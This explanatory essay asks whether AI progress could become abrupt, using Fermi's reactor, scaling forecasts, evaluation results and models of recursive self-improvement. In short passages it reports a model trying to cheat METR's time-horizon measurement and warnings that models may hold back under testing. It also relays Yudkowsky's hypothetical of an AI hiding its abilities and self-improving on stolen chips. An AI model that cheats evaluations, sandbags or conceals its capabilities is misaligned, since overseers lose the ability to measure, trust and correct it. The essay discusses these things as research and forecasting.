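In the speed of its feedback, AI development resembles engineered technology more than evolution. Researchers learn why an idea failed, combine separate improvements without waiting for generations of recombination, and can correct a system between versions. Training, whose individual steps nobody supervises, is the part most like selection, but it is much faster and gives more detailed feedback.

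Fast feedback does not guarantee smooth progress, however. The Wright brothers' quick wind-tunnel tests helped bring about powered flight, which arrived suddenly. Computer hardware also had short development cycles, but it improved smoothly for decades. Fast feedback helps people improve whatever they measure, but they can go a long time without thinking of a new idea to test.

A feedback loop that runs at a steady speed can be extremely fast without producing a discontinuity, because the earlier trend already includes its speed. A sudden change in speed can produce one. If a research cycle shrank overnight from a month to three days, and the gain per cycle stayed the same, the field would make ten years' worth of progress at the old rate in the next year, a discontinuity of nine years. After the first month, it would be only nine months ahead of the trend. The most plausible cause of such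 a change is AI systems taking over the research.

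## Whether intermediate systems can be observed

People would have the most time to prepare for AI systems taking over AI research if they could watch the weaker systems that come first. Whether an ability grows smoothly is a separate question from whether anyone can see a jump coming. The speed of transatlantic delivery jumped when missiles gained the range to cross the ocean, but anyone tracking rockets could have predicted it. The first nuclear reactor had a sharp threshold, and its builders knew almost exactly when they would cross it. An ability can also grow steadily inside a company while people outside see nothing until a release.

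### The Chicago reactor

In the autumn of 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues stacked layers of graphite bricks in a squash court at the University of Chicago, with lumps of uranium in alternate layers. In a small pile, so many neutrons escape that the reaction dies out. Each new layer reduces the share that escapes, until the pile becomes critical and the reaction sustains itself.

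Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity in the morning. The activity rose faster and faster as the pile grew, so the team could tell that the critical point was getting closer, but not at what size the pile would reach it. So Fermi plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the activity. In theory, this ratio stays constant as the pile grows if the material could only just sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile. With better material, the ratio falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical point.

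The readings below come from Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). The last column gives the layer at which a straight line through each ratio and the one above it reaches zero.

| Layers built | Activity of the foil | Radius² ÷ activity | Forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
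| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi put the true threshold at about layer 56. The straight-line forecasts placed it too early, which was safer than placing it too late, and they improved as the pile grew. Well before the critical layer, the team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and removed them once a day to check the pile. They added the last layer, the 57th, on the afternoon of 1 December. According to *Computations Forecast Success*, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson were then certain that the pile would sustain a chain reaction once they withdrew the cadmium. It did so the next day, and the reaction grew slowly enough that the team had time to stop it.

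Forecasts from before construction were less accurate. According to the United States Government's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height the most cautious estimates required. The designers had deliberately left a margin, and tests on smaller piles had slightly understated the quality of the materials.

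In Yudkowsky and Christiano's published discussion, Yudkowsky uses this reactor to argue that precursors need not matter, because an almost critical pile existed only an hour before the critical one. The earlier pile did produce almost nothing, but by layer 45 the team could estimate the threshold from its own readings to within about three layers.

The method worked because Fermi knew from theory what value the ratio would have at the threshold. AI developers have far more measurements, but no such theory for most abilities. Fermi's warning also reached very few people because the project was secret. The public first read about the reactor almost three years later.

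### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Long tasks can create a simpler kind of threshold in AI. If a single mistake ruins a 50-step task, a system that gets each step right with probability *p* finishes it with probability *p*⁵⁰. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from about 0.5% to about 60%. The average number of steps completed before the first mistake, *p* + *p*² + … + *p*⁵⁰, changes much more gradually.

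| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 50 steps | Average steps before a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 18 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 31 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 39 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 49 |

If a tester gives each system ten attempts and records only success or failure, a system with 80% reliability per step will almost certainly fail all ten, and one with 90% has a 95% chance of doing so. The two will usually look the same, although the second gets more than twice as far on average. Counting completed steps would reveal the improvement before the first success.

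The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system can't repair them. Real systems often detect and fix their own errors, so they can finish long tasks with lower reliability at each step than the calculation requires. If a new model is better at catching mistakes, its success rate may rise faster than the calculation predicts from its reliability per step.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

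In June 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published a survey of what they called emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). Typically, models did no better than chance at a task until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a developer might train a model and find that it has a dangerous ability that no earlier model had shown signs of.

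Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the scoring. They gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, and they also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2022 but thought it was an incomplete explanation, because some jumps also appeared in tasks where the model only had to choose the right category.

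The two groups were partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden result often depends on a quantity that changes smoothly. Forecasting the result also requires identifying that quantity beforehand and knowing how much of it the task needs. Fermi could do both, but Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth measures after the models existed.

### Predicting abilities before they appear

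Developers can forecast a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, quite accurately from smaller models, but particular abilities are harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyses data from two earlier projects and finds that performance on a given task more often than not follows no predictable law as models grow, even when the training data stay the same. Some tasks show no trend, while on others performance worsens at some sizes or suddenly improves. Better ways of measuring and fitting these trends might make some of them predictable.

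One approach is to find a measure that starts to change before the score does. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions written by stronger models and measured how strongly each model expected each word. They reasoned that a model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a good step. They ranked 18 models on tests they had not used to choose their measures, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss. They also used early stages of training to predict accuracy after 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

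An experiment on small models comes closest to Fermi's method. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points. Each model abruptly learned to continue a repeated passage by copying what had followed the same words earlier, but first it had to form an internal component that looks back at the previous word. The timing of this component predicted when the ability would appear, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A forecast based on loss gave only about 50 steps' warning. Howe used half the models to set the width of the forecast window, and the ability appeared within that window in all 15 of the others.

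Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the same component was useful for another reason. The component formed in all ten models that could never learn to copy, so every warning was a false alarm. A combined signal that also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms. The forecasts worked because researchers already knew which component the ability depended on. Nobody has a similar account of the components behind long-term planning or research judgement.

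Forecasting is also harder for reinforcement learning. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well forecasting methods could predict the rest of 682 real training runs from the first fifth of each. On their scale, 0 means no better than repeating the last value, and 1 is a perfect forecast. The best AI forecaster scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves but 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning. On those reward curves, the best conventional curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

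### From no successes to every run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI systems can break into simulated company networks without human help. The results below come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI's earlier tests, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), which gives the exact counts for the hardest network.

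| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier, easier one | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| An earlier, easier one | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| AISI's hardest | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| AISI's hardest | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| AISI's hardest | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the success rates do not show what the public could do with these models.

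A gradual fall in errors at each step could produce this pattern, but the fall would have to be very large. If success requires many independent steps and GPT-5.6 Sol had ten attempts, it would have an even chance of failing all ten with a success rate of 7%. GPT-6 Astra would have an even chance of succeeding in all eleven completed runs with a success rate of 94%. Going from 7% to 94% requires cutting the errors per step to roughly one-fortieth, almost regardless of the number of steps. More likely, the errors were not independent, since a model that lacks one essential skill will fail every time and a model that has it may succeed every time.

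Counting completed steps might have shown some of this earlier. For one of its earlier networks, which has 32 steps, AISI also reports the average number of steps each model completes. But a model that lacks an essential skill could stop at the same step in every run, and the average would not show how close it was to acquiring that skill.

OpenAI had some warning. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, it announced that early tests could not rule out "Critical", the highest risk level for hacking in its safety framework. AISI was still surprised by how quickly the network fell. The network had taken five months to design and build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

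### What hides the systems in between

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

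If every model came out after the same delay, say six months, outsiders would see the same curve of progress six months later. If companies hold models back for longer and longer, public progress looks slower than it is. When they release one, the public sees several steps at once.

Outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model from what it produces. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Such results show that a model has become very good at something, but not how its other abilities are changing.

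Independent assessors can see more, but they can't always publish it. Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose Anthropic's cuts.

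Tests can also stop showing progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive puzzles. A successor that made half as many mistakes would gain one point on FrontierMath and almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. A test can compare models only while some of them fail some of the time, and no tested model had such mixed results on AISI's hardest network.

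Replacing these tests is difficult. To measure time horizons, METR now needs tasks that take skilled people more than a day. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, with estimates of how long the longer tasks would take people. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

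Even a good test can mislead if the model doesn't attempt it honestly. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). METR also warns in a progress report (2026) that capable models may hold back when someone is testing them.

### What developers must disclose

Some American states now require developers to share information about advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Large developers must also regularly send state officials summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

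From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A similar Illinois law, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws requires a company to publish how capable its unreleased models are. California's summaries come closest, but they describe risks rather than abilities, and the public does not see them. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, whereas Fermi had a new reading every morning. Outside auditors could come closer to Fermi's daily readings if they saw unreleased models often enough, but a yearly audit would miss a lot when abilities can double several times a year.

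### Ancestors, products and secret projects

Nobody observed human intelligence evolve. Even someone who had measured hominid brains for millions of years would have struggled to forecast the result. Brain size grew fairly steadily, but extending that trend would only have predicted larger brains. It would not have predicted cities or nuclear reactors, because no theory linked a particular brain size to the start of cumulative culture.

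Most engineered products develop in public view. Customers buy each version of a ship or an aircraft, rivals examine it, and record keepers publish its speed. This openness does not prevent jumps, but it helps people notice the improvements that lead up to them. The atomic bomb was a leap in explosive power, and the Chicago reactor was one of the steps towards it. People inside the project could follow those steps, but secrecy hid them from almost everyone else.

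In this respect, AI is more like engineered technology than evolution, because its developers can measure every model they train. Outsiders can measure only the models that companies release or let them test. If companies keep their strongest models internal and use them for AI research, outsiders will be least able to observe the systems most likely to cause a sudden speed-up in AI progress.

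## Whether AI improves its own development

AI companies have a special reason to use their strongest models internally, because those models can help build their successors. Recursive improvement is a loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Forecasters who expect recursive improvement can accept that most technologies improved smoothly and still expect AI to be an exception.

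In the published discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that people have no experience of a self-improvement loop. Humans can't read their own source code, have no documentation for it, and can't copy themselves to experiment on. He describes, as one possibility among many, how an AI company might run into the loop. The company first tentatively uses an AI in a dozen experiments on building smaller AIs. It then has the next version work on improving itself, which produces a system much better at rebuilding AIs. The excited staff give that system ten times as much computing power. The resulting system is general enough to see that it should hide its abilities, and it keeps improving itself on stolen chips. Yudkowsky uses the scenario to show that an early version can contain 95% of the code and have nowhere near 95% of the effect.

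Yudkowsky is right that no earlier process had this kind of access to its own design. But earlier processes have sped up their own improvement. He mentions written language and science as points where human progress began to compound, and human culture improved the teaching that passed it on. For a forecast, it matters how much these feedback loops did without outside help and whether growth sped up as a result.

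### Earlier loops

Natural selection acts on the genes that control inheritance, so evolution can change how it searches. Sexual reproduction, which goes back at least a billion years, lets one descendant inherit useful mutations from both parents. In a 2016 experiment, Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai found that yeast populations that mated occasionally adapted faster over about a thousand generations than populations that only cloned themselves. But sex did not lead to a series of ever better ways of mating, and animals appeared only hundreds of millions of years later.

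Mutation rates can evolve too. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor, and they have been evolving in the laboratory ever since. After 50,000 generations, six of the twelve had mutation rates around a hundred times the ancestor's. These six improved somewhat faster than the others, but the gains in all twelve shrank as the easy improvements ran out. Most mutations are harmful, and one of the fast-mutating populations later evolved a lower rate.

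Science is more plausibly a feedback loop, because discoveries lead to instruments and methods that make further discoveries easier. Price, who modelled shared discoveries, also counted scientific journals. Their number had grown at a constant rate since 1750, doubling about every fifteen years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported that American research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had gradually fallen.

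Machine tools are the most literal case of a technology helping to improve itself. In 1774 John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore an iron cylinder accurately enough for James Watt's steam engine, and steam engines later powered ironworks and workshops. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut very accurate screws. Such a lathe uses a screw to guide its cutting tool, so a good lathe could make the key part of a better one. Britain's economic growth rose from roughly 1% to 2% a year over these decades, but machine tools were only one of many causes, and people designed every new tool.

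Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, by hand. They now place billions of transistors using software that runs on earlier chips. Even so, transistor density doubled about every two years for four decades, without speeding up. Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Better tools helped engineers maintain it as the work got harder.

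| Process | What it improved | What the loop still needed from outside | Did growth speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | How selection combines mutations | Mutations and changes in the environment | Adaptation sped up once |
| High mutation rates | The supply of new variants | The same | A little, and gains still shrank |
| Science | Methods and instruments | More scientists and more money | World output growth rose for two centuries, then levelled off |
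| Machine tools | Accuracy of the next tools | People to design them | Britain's growth roughly doubled, for many reasons |
| Chip design software | Design of the next chips | Engineers and factories | No |

AI Impacts argues more generally that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate what happens in the world. The existence of a loop in AI is therefore a weak reason by itself to expect an explosion. The group said it would change its mind if it had either a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop or a quantitative model, built on current relationships, that implied very fast growth.

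Historical feedback loops are poor evidence about what happens when a technology does most of the work of improving itself, because in every one of them the part that did not improve itself remained a large share of the work. In chip design, for example, transistor density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of density, which is a very high return. Density still grew at a steady rate because effort grew only as fast as companies could hire engineers and pay for laboratories. If the chips had done the research, research effort would have grown as the chips improved.

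### When a closed loop speeds up

Since 2021 Tom Davidson and others have been building the kind of model that AI Impacts asked for. It uses one number, the returns to research, or *r*, which is how many times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. If *S* is software efficiency and *E* is all the research effort so far, then

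*S* = *E*^*r*

To double *S*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. After each doubling of software efficiency, the same chips do twice as much research a month. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times the effort and gets it at twice the rate, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

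2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows exponentially. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |
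| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 44 months | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15.5 years | 510 years |

A closed loop does not by itself guarantee that progress will explode or stall, because the outcome depends on *r*. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 20.5 months. There is a limit to how much useful work a chip can do, so the formula must fail before then. With *r* at 0.5, efficiency keeps improving, but only by the same amount each month.

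### What *r* might be

Nobody keeps a record of all the effort that has gone into AI software, so estimates of *r* are rough. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records, and above 1 for some other fields, including computer vision. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued from such evidence that full automation of AI research could plausibly set off an accelerating loop, which they called a software intelligence explosion.

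Davidson and Tom Houlden then tried to estimate its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their model takes four main inputs: how much automation speeds up software progress at the start, the value of *r*, how far software is from its limits, and how much copies working at the same time get in one another's way. They drew *r* from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. At the low end, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the high end 0.6 times. The initial speed-up could be from twofold to 32-fold, and software could be between 6 and 16 factors of ten from its limits.

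Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the total from chips and software together in a recent year. Even ten years of progress in one would fall just short of a substantial discontinuity on the AI Impacts measure. But these probabilities mostly reflect how wide a range Davidson and Houlden gave their inputs. The chance of passing the three-year threshold also depends less on *r* than it seems to, because a large enough initial speed-up can produce three years of progress within a year even if the feedback loop is slowing down.

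### Whether chips hold the loop back

The formula treats thinking as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If AI systems produced a hundred times as many ideas but the company had no more chips to test them on, untested ideas would accumulate.

Economists describe such cases with a production function, such as one in which research effort per month is labour^*a* × computing power^(1 − *a*), where *a* measures how much labour matters. When AI labour doubles on fixed hardware, effort is multiplied by only 2^*a*, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last. If *a* is one half, the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 2. With *r* at 1.2, the central figure in Davidson and Houlden's range, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last.

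Under this function, companies can keep replacing chips with labour indefinitely, though less and less efficiently. If chips were harder to replace, there would be a limit to how fast research could go. The usual measure of how easily one input replaces the other is the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies shift between them when their relative price changes. The table shows the most that unlimited AI labour could speed up research on fixed hardware, assuming labour and chips start out equally important.

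| Elasticity | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Small differences in the elasticity matter a great deal when it is near 1. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more computing power per researcher. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of about 2.6, so chips and labour replace each other easily and there is no ceiling. They then counted how many experiments the size of a leading model the same computing power could run. That number per researcher had hardly changed, because leading models had grown so much, and the estimate fell to about zero.

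Their two answers put AI research at opposite ends of the table, so the data do not settle the dispute, but they do show that it depends on how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn from small experiments, as they often do now, AI could go on improving its own development for a long time on fixed hardware. If they can only tell whether a new method works by testing it at nearly full size, the supply of chips will limit progress. Even then, better software helps a little, because it cuts the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips can run more experiments. Late in 2025 Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed that companies test the question by giving research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

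### Mediocre self-improvement first

Christiano expects AI that is only mediocre at improving itself to arrive well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees that the mediocre system will come first, but expects it to arrive only a month before the great one, or possibly an hour. He argues that in simple models of self-improvement, a small difference in design can greatly change the outcome. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 others instead of 0.999, though the two designs are almost identical.

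If each improvement to an AI lets it find *k* more in the next research cycle, the first improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, counting itself. This is the same sum that gave the length of a chain of learners. The table shows the total for Yudkowsky's two values of *k*.

| Cycles | Total with *k* = 0.999 | Total with *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 630 | 1,700 |
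| 5,000 | 990 | 147,000 |

The gap is almost invisible for the first hundred cycles but eventually becomes huge. If a cycle is a week-long experiment, 5,000 cycles take 96 years. If it is an hour of work by AI agents, they take seven months. Yudkowsky's example therefore needs either very short cycles or a factor that keeps climbing. At a factor of 1.1, a hundred cycles would reach about the same total as 5,000 cycles at 1.001.

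The same sum also supports Christiano. At *k* = 0.9, each improvement that people make leads to ten in all, and at 0.99 it leads to a hundred. An AI company approaching the threshold would therefore see its research speed up a great deal before crossing it, just as Fermi's indium foil became more and more active. People would have time to react if the factor took years to go from 0.9 to 1.1. But while Fermi's team decided when to add each layer, in AI the improvements themselves would raise the factor, and nobody has measured how fast.

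Crossing *r* = 1 is less dramatic than crossing *k* = 1. If the first doubling again takes six months, a loop with *r* at 0.95 takes 71 months to make software a thousand times as efficient, and one with *r* at 1.05 takes 52. An abrupt change is more likely to come from AI taking over the research from people. AI Impacts notes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only slightly faster than the last, but that it could amount to one from a human point of view. It adds that the loop could begin once AI reaches human level at AI development, perhaps well before anyone considers it human-level in general.

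### The loop at Google in 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the leading companies' code, so their contribution to AI development should have had some visible effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components of the research with people still involved. According to the news site Decrypt, Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

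The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with roughly three quarters AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. AI's involvement about doubled in those five months, but the index's trend did not change. Writing code therefore can't have been the research bottleneck, at least over that period, although some of the benefit may take longer than five months to appear.

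Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 70% + 3% = 73% as long, so it is about 1.4 times faster. Even instant coding would barely improve on that. To go much faster, researchers would also have to spend less time choosing experiments, waiting for results and checking each other's work.

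In an interview published a month later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, instead called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. His statement and the earlier one can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, as they did for chips, a company needs more and more research effort just to stay on its trend, and AI may now provide much of the increase. Recursive self-improvement would then be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. The interview may also have been partly promotion. The News International reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure during the year, which would have helped regardless of how much AI contributed.

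In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini that writes and tests algorithms. It made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is recursive improvement in the full sense, because the model sped up its own training, but doubling the speed of training would take about 70 gains of that size. OpenAI's base models have been getting better at predicting text unusually fast since early 2026, but that doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI's own work.

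### How much AI speeds up the researchers

Most companies' estimates of their own speed-up come from asking staff. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and felt about 50% more productive. They would not otherwise have done about 27% of the work Claude helped with, such as small tools and tidying up. Saving an hour on such a task is worth less than saving one on a task that was holding up a project.

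Self-reports can also be wrong about whether AI speeds work up or slows it down. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence about the size of the effect now. But it is a reason to doubt a company's report of a large speed-up if the report is based on staff feeling faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many programmers refused to give up AI on the tasks they cared about, and METR warned that its new figures were unreliable.

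People who know the field well still draw opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held in July 2025. Leading companies were already using AI systems in their research. Some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming and might make AI much harder to understand and control, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Up to a point, both views predict the same things. Chip design software, for example, was an ordinary tool for forty years and never took over the whole job, but it would have looked just as ordinary even if it had been a year away from doing so.

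### Using the comparisons before and after the loop closes

Neither evolution nor technology offers an example of a closed loop, in which the thing being developed runs its own development. This does not seem to make them useless for forecasting AI, because under Bartha's conditions for a good analogy, a difference spoils the argument if it would stop the source's mechanism from working in the target. While people still choose the experiments and fix the mistakes, the pace of AI research depends on staff, money and chips, as it does for other technologies, so the record of how often technologies made sudden advances is relevant for that period. Partly closed loops also have many precedents, most of them unspectacular.

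Once the loop closes, trends in other technologies become an unreliable guide to AI, because their pace depended on how quickly human effort grew. Their returns to research can still be informative. Chips improved steadily under human research, at about five doublings per doubling of effort. The formula predicts that the same returns would produce an explosion in a fully closed loop with no bottlenecks, which someone extrapolating the steady trend would not expect. In 2013, Yudkowsky argued similarly from hominid evolution. He took an estimate of returns from a process that could not redesign itself and asked what would happen to minds that could.

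This use of the record is riskier than extending a trend, because an estimate of *r* comes from a few doublings of human effort, and a forecast of a closed loop applies it to dozens of doublings of machine effort. Some parts of AI development would also be slow to change. A chip factory takes years to build even with better designers, so hardware could keep improving at about its old pace after software progress had departed from its trend.

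The change from one period to the other may not have a clear date. The share of code that AI writes is a bad measure of it, as Google's figures show. A better measure is how much slower research would go without AI, and eventually how much slower it would go without people. A company could test the first by taking AI away from a few randomly chosen teams for a month, though METR's trouble with its second experiment suggests few teams would volunteer.

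## Whether AI progress from 2024 to 2026 was smooth or abrupt

People still directed AI research from 2024 to 2026, so the record of other technologies should be a fair guide to AI progress in that period. Christiano's comparison with technology implies steady gains in whatever developers are trying to improve, with useful but flawed systems changing the economy along the way. Kapoor and Narayanan expected the economic changes to take much longer. Pope, who argues from culture, expected AI to gain abilities as developers gave it new data, without one general leap. The comparison with evolution implies a leap but not when it would happen.

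The table applies AI Impacts' formula to three measures of AI progress. At the earlier rates, time horizons doubled every seven months, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year and later by 14, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year.

| Measure and period | Change | Months of progress at the earlier rate | Months elapsed | Size of discontinuity in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
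| Time horizon, November 2025 to February 2026 | 5 to 12 hours | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Time horizon, March 2025 to November 2026 | 50 minutes to 27 hours | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Epoch index, June to December 2024 | 130.0 to 142.7 | 25 | 6 | 19 |
| Epoch index, December 2024 to November 2026 | 142.7 to 174 | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| Pretraining loss, February to November 2026 | down by about 0.12 | 64 | 9 | 55 |

The largest figure here is less than half of the 120 months (ten years) that AI Impacts counts as substantial, and most rows add up the gains of several models.

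This test is lenient for measures that change so fast. At the old rate, ten years of progress from a 50-minute horizon would have produced a model that could do tasks that take a person about 60 working years. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the rates of progress changed and whether anyone predicted the changes.

### Time horizons

METR estimates time horizons by timing skilled people on each task and fitting a curve to an AI system's results. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of March 2025, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

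An increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about 32-fold, or five doublings. Over twenty months, that is one doubling every four months. A steady doubling every 3.6 months would have reached 39 hours.

The two endpoints come from different sets of tasks, so the four-month figure is approximate. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the older set, which has few tasks that long. For the newer set, METR estimated the human times for the longer tasks.

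The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

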